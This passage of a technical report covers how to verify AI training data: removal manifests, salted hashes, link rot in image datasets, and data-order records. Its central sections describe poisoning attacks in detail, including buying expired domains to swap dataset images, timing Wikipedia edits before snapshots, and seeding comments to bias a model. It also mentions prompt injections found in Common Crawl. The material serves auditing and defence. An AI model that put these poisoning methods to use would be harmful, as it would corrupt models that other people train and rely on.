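The developer also publishes a signed list of removals, giving each document's position, hash, removal date and general reason for removal. An outsider can remove the listed entries from the original manifest and compare the rest with the current files. Any other missing or altered document is an unannounced change. The list should also give each removed document's length in tokens. If a 1,000-token document is removed from the training stream, every later token shifts 1,000 places earlier, or 1,001 if the document's separator is removed too. An outsider who knows the length can leave a gap of that size to keep the later sequences aligned.

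These records don't show what was in the deleted text. A developer could train on 250 poisoned documents, then remove them and cite privacy as the reason. To rule this out, an authorised auditor, such as a regulator or a research institute, could hold the full corpus in confidence, hash the removed documents, compare the results with the manifest, and read the text. Universities already store corpora of this size. Hyak's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset*, for example, describes a copy of the OLMo 2 data on a University of Washington cluster. But some material is illegal for almost anyone to hold, and a legal order to erase personal data might also cover the auditor's copy, so in those cases only the hash would remain.

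Keeping a deleted document's hash may be a privacy problem, because people can use it to confirm guesses about the text. Suppose the document was one line with a person's name, date of birth and diagnosis. Someone who knew the name, diagnosis and format could hash the line with each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and see which one matched. A ten-digit telephone number takes up to 10 billion guesses, which a good graphics card can make in seconds. A long web page is much harder to guess, but anyone who has its exact text could confirm that it was in the corpus. European data protection authorities generally treat a hash of personal data as pseudonymous, so privacy law may still apply to it.

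The usual solution is to salt the hashes, which means adding a random value, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. If the salt is secret and 128 bits long, anyone testing a guess about the text would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. The developer can store each salt beside its document so that anyone who downloads the document can still check the hash. When a removal request arrives, the developer can delete both from the public files. For a corpus the size of Open-1B's, the salts would take up about 5.3 gigabytes.

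Salting doesn't help against someone who saved the salt earlier, although anyone who downloaded the salt with the document already has the text. Salting also prevents outsiders from finding the same document in two corpora by comparing hashes, since each copy has a different salt. The auditor must keep the salts of deleted documents, because without them nobody can show that a surviving copy matches the manifest.

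### Text that the developer can't release

Some corpora are published incomplete because the developer has a licence to train on certain texts but not to redistribute them. One example is the corpus for Soofi S, a German-English model with 31.6 billion parameters that a German consortium trained between March and May 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the token count, number of repetitions and share of the mixture for each data source, and list the sources they considered but left out. They also publish scripts for rebuilding the data where licences allow. For commercially licensed sources, they promise aggregate statistics and exact figures for their place in the mixture.

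This is far more than most developers disclose, but the totals don't identify which texts were used. The consortium could swap one licensed article for another of the same length without changing any published number. Outsiders can rebuild and check the public sources, but probably not complete batches. Each update in the main stages used 3,072 sequences, so if licensed text supplied 1% of them, an average batch would contain about 31 sequences that no outsider could obtain.

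In the first phase, Droste and colleagues assembled a pool of about 23.1 trillion tokens from public sources and trained on 20 trillion. Someone who rebuilt the whole pool would still need the data order to know which 3 trillion or so tokens the model never saw. The pool's size is also approximate because it is based on estimates from the sources' dataset cards.

A salted manifest would work for licensed text as well as for deleted text. The developer could publish a hash for every licensed document and give the salts and texts to an auditor. Publishers already have their own articles, so they could check them too if the developer gave them the salts and the exact rule for turning an article into bytes. Each publisher could confirm that its articles were in the declared corpus without seeing anyone else's.

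## Link rot in datasets distributed as web addresses

FineWeb is distributed as text, but LAION-400M is distributed as a table of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each, so users have to fetch the images from the websites that host them. Many large image-text datasets, which developers use to train image generators and models that match images to descriptions, work this way. A hash of the table can show that two people have the same list, but not that they have the same images, because website owners can change or delete an image at any time. The gradual loss of content at the listed addresses is called link rot.

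### Why publishers list addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for distributing datasets as web addresses: storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images in LAION-5B fill several hundred terabytes. A publisher who lists only addresses doesn't hand out copies of other people's photographs, and someone who takes a photograph off their own website also removes it from future downloads. *RefinedGAW* provides addresses and descriptive data instead of text because European copyright law is less settled on sharing a corpus than on analysing one. Publishers still release datasets this way, and *LAION-BVD* (2026), for example, includes 1.3 billion links to videos.

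Because of link rot, each downloader builds a different dataset. Carlini and colleagues monitored requests for some of the images listed in these datasets for a year from August 2022. They counted at least 29 downloads a month of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a Google dataset from 2018 with 3.3 million images, and at least 10 a month of LAION-400M. Downloading a related dataset of 12 million images took some people a few hours and others several weeks, so even a single download may not capture the web at one moment.

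The downloading software adds further differences. The standard tool, img2dataset, can resize pictures before saving them. The script for DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses, blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

Some downloaders also replace missing images. *Theia* (2026) needed exactly 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident photographs. Whenever a download failed permanently, the software took another address from the remaining 1.7 million. Anyone who repeated this a year later would also get 100,000 pictures, but not the same set.

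### How an entry fails

Two kinds of failure are easy to notice. The image or its whole website may be gone, so the server returns a "not found" error or the site's domain name no longer works. Or the image may still be online, but the server blocks automated downloads.

Other failures are silent because the downloader still receives a file, so a count of successful downloads misses them. A website may have recompressed the image, cropped it, or replaced it with a larger version. The picture looks much the same, but its bytes and hash are different. The address may also now serve something else, such as a new owner's advertisement, an error page with an image's file name, or a picture planted by an attacker.

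### How much has changed

CC3M gives the clearest measurement because Carlini and colleagues had the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the same addresses again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. About 12% of the dataset had disappeared and another 55% had changed, so counting only dead links would have missed about four fifths of the missing or changed images.

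The makers of LAION-400M had not kept the original image files, so Carlini and colleagues compared CLIP embeddings to check for changes. The CLIP model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar images similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which equals 1 if they point in the same direction. They counted an image as changed if its similarity to the original was below 0.99. By this test, 175 million images (about 43% of the dataset) had changed by April 2022, and 183 million (about 45%) had changed by August 2022.

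These figures are harder to interpret than the CC3M result. The test found 175 million changes in the first five months after LAION released the dataset in November 2021, but only 8 million more in the next four. At a steady rate, the second period would have added about 140 million. Some of the early changes may come from differences in how the two groups resized or processed the images, which could push an unchanged image below such a strict threshold. The test also can't distinguish a resized image from a replaced one.

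More recent measurements of DataComp cover only whether the images can still be downloaded. The makers of CommonPool had downloaded every listed image by March 2023. Three studies report later attempts to download the images: *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

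| Study | Date | Addresses tried | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | April 2025 | 12.8 million | 78.6% |
| *How Do Data Owners Say No?* | 2025 | 12.8 million | 76.6% |
| *How Do Data Owners Say No?* | 2025 | 128.0 million | 76.8% |
| Oh and colleagues | To 3 April 2026 | 371.8 million | 76.1% |

The first two rows cover the same list of addresses, but the second group obtained roughly a quarter of a million fewer images. Oh and colleagues then discarded images with a side shorter than 256 pixels and files that failed other checks. They kept 147.0 million images, or 39.6% of the addresses they had tried. Most of this second loss came from the size limit rather than link rot.

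Many downloads fail because the server refuses the request. In the 2025 audit by Hong and colleagues, 35.4% of failed downloads were dead links and 19.0% were refusals. Some refused images opened normally when the researchers tried them by hand, which suggests that the servers were blocking the download script. Oh and colleagues got slightly more refusals (24.0 million) than "not found" errors (23.6 million). How much of a dataset an outsider can download may therefore depend on their software and network as well as on the date.

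There is less evidence for Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the dataset's English-language portion and describes a large part of the images as unavailable, but gives no percentage. The researchers tested addresses at random until they had 10,000 that worked.

Link rot also affects text datasets. *RefinedGAW* reports an attempt on 3 August 2026 to download a sample of its sources again. The attempt retrieved 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF documents, but recovered the exact original text for only 5% of the pages and 8% of the PDFs. Changes to the web explain only part of this loss. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files, but the text-recognition software reproduced the stored text from only 36% of these. The software's output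 can vary between runs, so publishers of such data need to record hashes of both the source file and the extracted text.

### Why a later download can't verify an earlier model

If a developer trained an image model in 2022 on the pictures then available through LAION-5B, an outsider in 2026 can still check the captions, which are in the published table. They can't check the pictures in the same way. A dishonest developer could train on an undeclared picture and claim that one of the listed addresses used to serve it, and nobody could disprove this without a copy or hash of what the address served at the time.

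The outsider also can't repeat the training. Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with 3,072 image-caption pairs per batch. If 21.4% of the images were missing, as in the April 2025 download of CommonPool, a batch would lack about 657 images on average. This type of training compares every image in a batch with every caption, so the missing images would also change what the model learned from the others.

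Link rot also weakens tests of a model's behaviour, because these tests need examples known to have been in the training data. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) studied whether a tester could recognise Stable Diffusion's training images. About 10% of the LAION-5B links were already dead, and the images at the live links might have changed, so the researchers couldn't guarantee that every image they listed as a training example had been used in training.

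Checking only the surviving entries doesn't solve this, because they are not a random sample. *RefinedGAW* reports that 19% of the web pages from a February 2013 crawl could still be downloaded, compared with 75% of those from a June 2025 crawl. The surviving pages are therefore much more recent than the corpus as a whole. An auditor who used them to estimate how much of the training data came from a particular year or subject could be badly wrong.

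Lost and surviving images in CommonPool differ little on average. In samples of 1,000, the lost images had slightly more detected faces (0.587 per image against 0.558) and matched their captions slightly better. But images from the same website tend to disappear together. Of the 2.7 million images that Hong and colleagues failed to download, 1.5 million came from sites where every download failed. One site that now shows a login page accounted for 0.4% of the collection. A specialised subject that depended on a few such sites could vanish from the surviving data even if the overall averages changed little.

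### Exact and perceptual hashes

The easiest remedy is to add a cryptographic hash of each image file to the table, so that downloaders can reject any file that doesn't match. For the 5.53 billion entries in Re-LAION-5B, SHA-256 hashes would take up about 177 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the images need. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers of ten datasets, the publishers of six, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began releasing SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset.

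Hashes help only if downloaders check them. Two older collections of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The hashes must also cover the images themselves. LAION once published hashes for LAION-5B that covered only the text of each address and caption, so they would have stayed the same if somebody had replaced every picture.

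A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the hash was computed. LAION (2024) says it assembled LAION-5B from web data up to September 2022 and computed the image hashes in early 2023. A match therefore can't confirm what the first version of Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was trained on. LAION also says it used MD5, which can't rule out deliberate forgery.

The main drawback of exact hashes is lost data. In 2023, a strict check on CC3M would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million available images, many of which may only have been recompressed or resized. Losing this much data encourages people to turn the check off.

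A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it describes what the image looks like. A common method shrinks the image to a small greyscale square, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and uses one bit for each of 64 measurements to record whether it is above the median. Resizing a photograph might flip two or three of the 64 bits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 32. The user chooses how many bits can differ before two images no longer count as a match. At 8 bytes each, perceptual hashes for Re-LAION-5B would take about 44 gigabytes. COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million image addresses, already includes perceptual hashes.

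Because perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, an attacker can alter a harmful image until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent poisoning. Perceptual hashes are also too loose for repeating a training run, because a recompressed image has slightly different pixels and produces a slightly different update to the model's weights.

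For verification, a publisher should therefore provide both an exact hash and a perceptual hash of each image, although neither can recover an image that is no longer available. The exact hash shows whether a file is the one the developer used. If it isn't, the perceptual hash gives some indication of whether the website resized the image or replaced it.

### Archives and full copies

Public web archives hold some of the missing images. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of their failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found records for 21.3%. If every record contained the right picture, this would raise the recoverable share of their CommonPool sample from 78.6% to about 83%. The true figure is probably lower, because the archive may have saved an address at a different time from the dataset's makers, when it served something else. The archive is free to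 use, but millions of requests would take a long time and put a heavy load on the nonprofit that runs it.

A full central copy solves the problem more completely. Collecting the files is fairly easy. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that ten machines could download all 5 billion images in a week. Keeping and sharing them is harder. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 300 terabytes would cost $6,000 a month, and the publisher would also pay for the data each user downloads. Above all, the publisher needs the legal right to distribute the images.

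*Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the legal problem by using about 12 million images believed to be in the public domain. Its creators host the files, so museums and other public institutions don't have to pay to serve them to every downloader. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a similar collection, CommonCatalog, made from openly licensed photographs. These restrictions narrow the choice of images, and openly licensed photographs rarely come with the captions that training requires.

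A central copy of a dataset can still change. When an image has to be replaced, *Public Domain 12M* substitutes a similar one from about 25 million others. This keeps the dataset useful for training, but an outsider checking an older model needs the earlier version or at least its hashes. The open Apertus project records a fixed version and a download script for each source of its image data, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) still lists unavailable addresses among the difficulties of preparing the data.

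If the law prohibits a public copy, the developer or an auditor can keep a private one, as with deleted or licensed text. The *RefinedGAW* team says it may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication studies. For an image dataset, somebody would have to pay to store the files for as long as anyone might want to check the model.

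## Poisoning a dataset between collection and use

Link rot changes a dataset by accident, but an attacker can also change one on purpose. Carlini and colleagues introduced two attacks that work even when everyone who makes, hosts and downloads the dataset is honest. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed web address serves, so later downloaders get different data from the dataset's maker. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a short-lived malicious edit just before a scheduled snapshot captures it. Checking hashes will reveal split-view poisoning but not frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot when it is hashed.

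### Taking over a listed address

When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses and captions, the images at those addresses can change after the dataset's maker looks at them, though people who use the list assume they haven't. A website's owner leases its domain name, usually a year at a time. If the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and decide what every address under that name serves. The new owner can change the images but not the captions, which are in the published list.

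In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets and counted the images on expired domains. They also monitored how often people still downloaded each dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 2 |
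| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 33 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 15 |

The first three datasets together make up LAION-5B. Older datasets generally had more images on expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with less than $10,000 could have bought domains holding 0.15% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired by then.

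An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively, for about $60 a year. For $10,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The 2024 version of the paper gives the same range in its text for a budget of $1,000, but its table gives about 0.01% to 0.61% for that budget.

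The attack reaches only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and logged the traffic. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, including many from ordinary visitors and search engines, so the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC3M, 64 of 2,401 computers met both conditions.

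Over six months, more than 800 downloads met both conditions, and an attacker with the same domains could have poisoned all of them. The method misses anyone who spread a download over several computers. It also misses people who fetched only part of a dataset, which is common with the largest datasets. For example, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

### Looking for real attacks

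Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used split-view poisoning by looking for domains that had changed owners since each dataset's release and now served different images. They checked every CC3M domain with more than ten images and found one match, bought by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no malicious domains in LAION-400M.

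In the LAION-400M search, the researchers examined only a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker who altered a few images on each of many small domains could easily have escaped notice.

Criminals take over expired domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a study of how websites depend on outside code, describes a campaign reported in 2022 in which attackers registered the old domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from that domain, which the attackers used to steal customers' card details.

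### The effect of 1,000 replaced images

In earlier poisoning experiments, the attacker could write the captions as well as replace the images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing images alone was enough by training a CLIP-style model on a local copy of LAION-400M that they had altered. They replaced only images hosted on domains that were for sale. Buying all the domains used for either of their two goals would have cost no more than $1,000.

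The first goal was to make the model mislabel a particular picture, for instance as an apple. The researchers found 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples and replaced them with the target picture. A CLIP-style model learns to associate each image with its caption, so it was repeatedly trained on the target picture paired with captions mentioning apples. They did this for ten pictures, each with a different label, and the model gave the wrong label to 60% of them. The second goal was to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe. The success rate was 90% according to the paper's appendix and "above 90%" according to its main text.

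For each target picture, the researchers replaced about 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates come from ten pictures per goal and a single training run, so they are a rough guide to how often the attack would work. The experiment does show that an attacker can control what a model learns about a chosen picture even if they can't change the captions.

By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so an outsider would struggle to spot 1,000 among them that an attacker had replaced. Someone who knew which picture the attacker had targeted could search for copies of it, but otherwise the number of changed images would not look unusual.

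### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Frontrunning works against datasets whose makers publish full copies of their content, such as Wikipedia. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers rely on this when they train on Wikipedia text. But they get the text from regular snapshots, because Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, asks them to use these instead of collecting it from the live site. If a snapshot includes a malicious edit, the edit stays there even after a volunteer has corrected the live article.

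At the time of the study, Wikimedia took snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, at about the same pace each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use earlier snapshots to predict most articles' copying times to within about 30 minutes.

An edit gets into the snapshot if the attacker makes it before the software copies the article and nobody undoes it first. The researchers knew only the earliest and latest times that each article could have been copied. To be cautious, they assumed that an edit failed if it came after the earliest time, and that volunteers had until the latest time to undo it. On these assumptions, an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

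A simpler calculation gives a higher figure of about 32%. An attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, and about 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had lasted longer than that. If Wikimedia's software captured 6.5% of malicious edits, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 to get 250 into a snapshot. Wikipedia would probably block an attacker long before that, but someone who wanted to alter a few particular articles could try several times on each.

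The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The share of articles that an attacker could have poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 languages were more exposed than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the copying time of each article easier to predict. Training datasets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

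Carlini and colleagues based all these estimates on 18 months of public edit records, identifying reversals from editors' comments. They didn't edit Wikipedia themselves because doing so could have harmed its volunteers and readers. Their method captures only edits that somebody noticed and undid. A plausible false statement that nobody questioned would remain in every later snapshot, so the attacker wouldn't need to time it.

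### Why hashes stop only one of the attacks

Suppose a dataset's maker records the hash of a photograph in March. An attacker takes over the website in June and replaces the photograph, and a developer downloads it in July. The new file's hash doesn't match the one recorded in March, so the downloading software can reject the file.

Suppose an attacker edits a Wikipedia article at 13:50, Wikimedia's software copies it at 14:10, and a volunteer undoes the edit at 14:30. Wikimedia then computes a hash of the finished snapshot. Everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the file Wikimedia published, so the hash matches even though the file contains the malicious edit.

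The check can detect a replacement only if the attacker makes it after somebody records the hash, so a split-view attack can also get past the check if the dataset's maker computes the hashes too late. If someone had replaced a LAION-5B image in the months after LAION collected the addresses but before it hashed the images, LAION would have recorded the hash of the replacement, and the check would have rejected the original.

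A corpus can contain poisoned documents even if an outsider has confirmed every byte of it and shown that the released weights came from it and nothing else. For Wikipedia, an outsider can use the public edit history to find edits that the dataset captured and a volunteer soon reverted.

### Adding hashes to the lists

Six datasets gained image hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their publishers: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes. Of the remaining two, VGG Face had none and COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes.

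Even the MD5 hashes that LAION says it used for LAION-5B would stop a stranger who takes over an expired domain, because the stranger would need a new image with the same hash as someone else's photograph. But they wouldn't stop a website's original owner who had prepared two different images with the same hash before LAION computed it.

About three quarters of the requests the researchers logged came from img2dataset, so its optional hash check could protect most downloaders if they turned it on. The researchers also stored separate backup copies of the hashes for datasets where they had the original images or something close to them. With a separate copy, an outsider can detect if someone has changed both an image and its listed hash.

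### Protecting snapshots

Hashes can't stop frontrunning, so Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia takes its snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a particular one. If volunteers take an average time Δ to undo vandalism and the snapshot takes time *T*, the protected share of articles is roughly

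1 − Δ/*T*

With Δ at about 2.5 hours and the copying spread over 24 hours, the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles.

The remaining 10.5% is more than the 6.5% that they estimated an attacker could poison without the defence, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the 6.5% comes from deliberately cautious assumptions. Compared with the simpler estimate of 32%, random order would cut the attacker's success rate by about two thirds. It would work less well against an attacker who used several accounts to restore the edit each time a volunteer removed it.

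The second proposal is a holding period. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. It would apply only trusted editors' corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove accurate text. On English Wikipedia, volunteers undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, according to the study. Waiting a day would therefore leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot as waiting five minutes.

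Both defences depend on volunteers noticing the problem, so they offer less protection for articles with few readers and languages with few editors. Neither would remove an edit that looks correct to a human reader but is meant to influence a model.

### Wikimedia's new exports

Wikimedia has since deprecated the XML snapshot system that Carlini and colleagues studied, and it now directs users to new files called MediaWiki Content File Exports. It still provides the old snapshots each month, so developers may continue to use them. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives two reasons for the move: more dependable service and the chance to shut down the old export system.

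The new files come from a central table of article text. According to Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, the table holds the current version of every page on every wiki, and staff built it partly to supply the exports. New edits typically reach Wikimedia's data system after about an hour. The 6.5% estimate depended on the old software's article-by-article schedule, so it doesn't apply to the new exports.

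The new system doesn't necessarily prevent frontrunning. Wikimedia files the exports under fixed dates, such as 1 January 2026, so an attacker may still be able to guess roughly when to act. Wikimedia's planning tasks for the table and the exports mention neither a random order nor a holding period. Wikimedia also planned a daily comparison between its data system and the live database to find missing or incorrect records. This would catch copying errors, but it would miss a malicious edit because the edit would appear in both places.

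Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records that staff replaced the exports' weaker MD5 and SHA-1 checksums with SHA-256 in late 2025. Each export now includes a list of hashes that standard software can check. A developer can use the list to confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, and an outsider can later confirm that the developer used the same export.

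Another possible defence is to estimate how likely each edit is to be undone. In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's commercial data service, added "revert risk" information to its feeds for Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of facts. A developer could leave out high-risk edits or wait for someone to review them. Like a holding period, this would work better against obvious vandalism than against a careful lie.

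### Common Crawl

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of most modern corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, compared with 97% from Common Crawl. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb come entirely from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl visits billions of web pages roughly once a month and stores what it receives. An attacker who takes over an expired domain that Common Crawl has visited before can wait for its crawler to return. The attacker can leave the harmful text in place indefinitely because the site, unlike Wikipedia, has no volunteers to remove it. Carlini and colleagues considered this attack but didn't carry it out.

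Poisoning a large part of Common Crawl would be impractical, but developers train on much smaller selections. One megabyte of added text would make up about 0.00000025% of a monthly crawl. If the same text passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl, it would make up about 0.0012% of the English portion and 9.1% of the much smaller portion in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

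An attacker can also add text to other people's websites, for example through the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied. They found that online advertisements wouldn't work the same way. Most advertisements appear only after a browser runs code on the page, and Common Crawl stores the page before that code runs.

To see whether such comments could influence a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. They added short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company's name in new sentences. The table shows the results for the largest model.

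| Poisoned share of training tokens | After pretraining | After fine-tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest amount of poisoned data, about 520,000 tokens, shifted the model's preferences after pretraining. Most of the effect disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean conversations. More of the effect remained in the smallest models, so the risk from this kind of poisoning may be lower for large assistants. The experiment didn't test backdoors with a hidden trigger, which may survive fine-tuning better.

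Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training, or treat pages with open comment forms more cautiously. Developers could also compare each page with earlier crawls to look for new text from users. That is only possible for pages that have been crawled before, and in a crawl from autumn 2022, about 1.3 billion of the 3.15 billion pages came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited.

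A dishonest developer could also put poisoned documents on ordinary websites, wait for Common Crawl to collect them, and then publish and train on a corpus that includes them. The developer's claim to have trained on the published corpus would still be true.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Deliberately misleading text has reached both Common Crawl and a published training corpus. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. Some, called "tarpits", trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes.

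The researchers collected web addresses shared on Reddit and found eight sites that appeared to run such tools. They downloaded every page Common Crawl had stored from these sites between January and June 2026. Three of the sites had contributed 564 different documents.

| Site | Times captured | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
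| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

In FineWeb, they also found one page from the tarpit Nepenthes, captured in early 2025. Tarpit pages are mostly nonsense meant to waste a crawler's time, so a single page is unlikely to affect a model. Poison Fountain is a more direct attempt to damage training data. In a sample of 322 of its documents, 68% contained a factual error, a misused programming function or faulty logic.

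The actual exposure was small. The developers of the three tools ran the three sites themselves, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site in the group. The researchers started from publicly shared addresses, so their search would probably miss an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. They didn't show that any stored document had changed a model's behaviour.

Automatic filters may not keep such material out. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters that BigCode used for StarCoder2, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is properly formatted and free of duplicates but don't test whether it works correctly. For the code to enter a dataset like StarCoder2's, though, somebody would first have to upload it to a public repository.

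Hashes can't identify Poison Fountain's output either. The service generates new text for nearly every request, so a list of known bad hashes would almost never match the next document. If a dataset listed one of the service's addresses, each downloader would receive different text.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found another kind of hostile text, prompt injections, on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl. These are instructions intended to take control of an AI system that reads the page. Many of the pages had been online for a long time. The people who wrote the injections were generally trying to influence systems that browse the web, so the pages aren't evidence of deliberate attacks on training data. They can still end up in a corpus if a developer's filters don't remove them.

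## Recording the order in which data was used

An outsider with a developer's exact corpus still doesn't know which text went into which batch, because that depends on a series of processing steps whose settings the developer chooses. A data-order record contains what someone else needs to rebuild the exact sequence of batches. It can be a full list of the training sequences in the order the model received them, or a seed and the code that turns it into such a list.

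### From document to batch

The developer's filters keep or remove each article in a web corpus, often based on a quality score. Deduplication software then looks for near-copies. *Pythia* reports that EleutherAI deduplicated the Pile using the MinHashLSH method with a similarity threshold of 0.87. If the corpus contains two versions of an article, the version that the software keeps may depend on which one it reached first. Source weighting then determines how many times, if any, the article is used in training.

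The software then tokenises the article and packs it into sequences with neighbouring articles. It shuffles the sequences to set their order. Finally, it divides each batch among the processors, usually GPUs, that train the model together.

| Step | What the developer has to record |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Code version, thresholds and the weights of any quality classifier |
| Deduplication | Method, threshold and the order in which the software compared documents |
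| Source weighting | Each source's share or number of repeats, and the rule for picking the next source |
| Tokenising | A hash of the tokeniser's files, and any separator tokens |
| Packing | Sequence length, packing method, order of the files and treatment of leftover tokens |
| Shuffling | Seed, random number generator and software version, or the shuffled list itself |
| Sharing among processors | The rule, and the number of processors if it affects the batches |
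| Masking | The rule for sequences that the model receives but doesn't learn from |

If the developer published and hashed the corpus after filtering and deduplication, an outsider can start from the third row.

Packing, the step that arranges documents into training sequences, is easy to overlook, but the same documents and seed give different sequences under different packing methods. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, a guide to Ai2's current training library, describes several methods. The simplest joins all the documents and cuts the result at fixed intervals. Others fit whole documents into sequences with as little empty space as possible, pad each document to a fixed length, or interleave pieces of different documents.

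Even the division of a corpus into files can change the sequences a model trains on. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the second training stage of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B model with some of the text replaced. The data for this stage consist of 576 token files with about 51.5 billion tokens in total. Ai2's software cuts each file separately into sequences of 4,096 tokens and drops the remainder, which comes to about 1.17 million tokens across all the files. Merging the files would move the cuts and change most of the sequences.

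A document can also be in a batch without affecting the weights. Ai2's software masks any sequence in which a string of 1 to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row, so the model learns nothing from it. In the repeated run, this rule masked 43 of the inserted sequences, including every sequence from two of the inserted documents.

### A toy run with two and three processors

Suppose six documents have 7, 10, 5, 12, 6 and 8 tokens, including separators. Joined, they make 48 tokens. Cutting after every fourth token gives 12 sequences, and sequence 2 contains the last three tokens of the first document and the first token of the second. Each batch has six sequences, so one pass through the data takes two batches.

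The seed is 18. To shuffle *n* sequences, the toy software multiplies each place in the order by the seed, divides by *n* + 1 and uses the remainder as the sequence number. When it shuffles all 12 sequences, the first place gets sequence 18 mod 13 = 5, the second gets sequence 36 mod 13 = 10, and so on.

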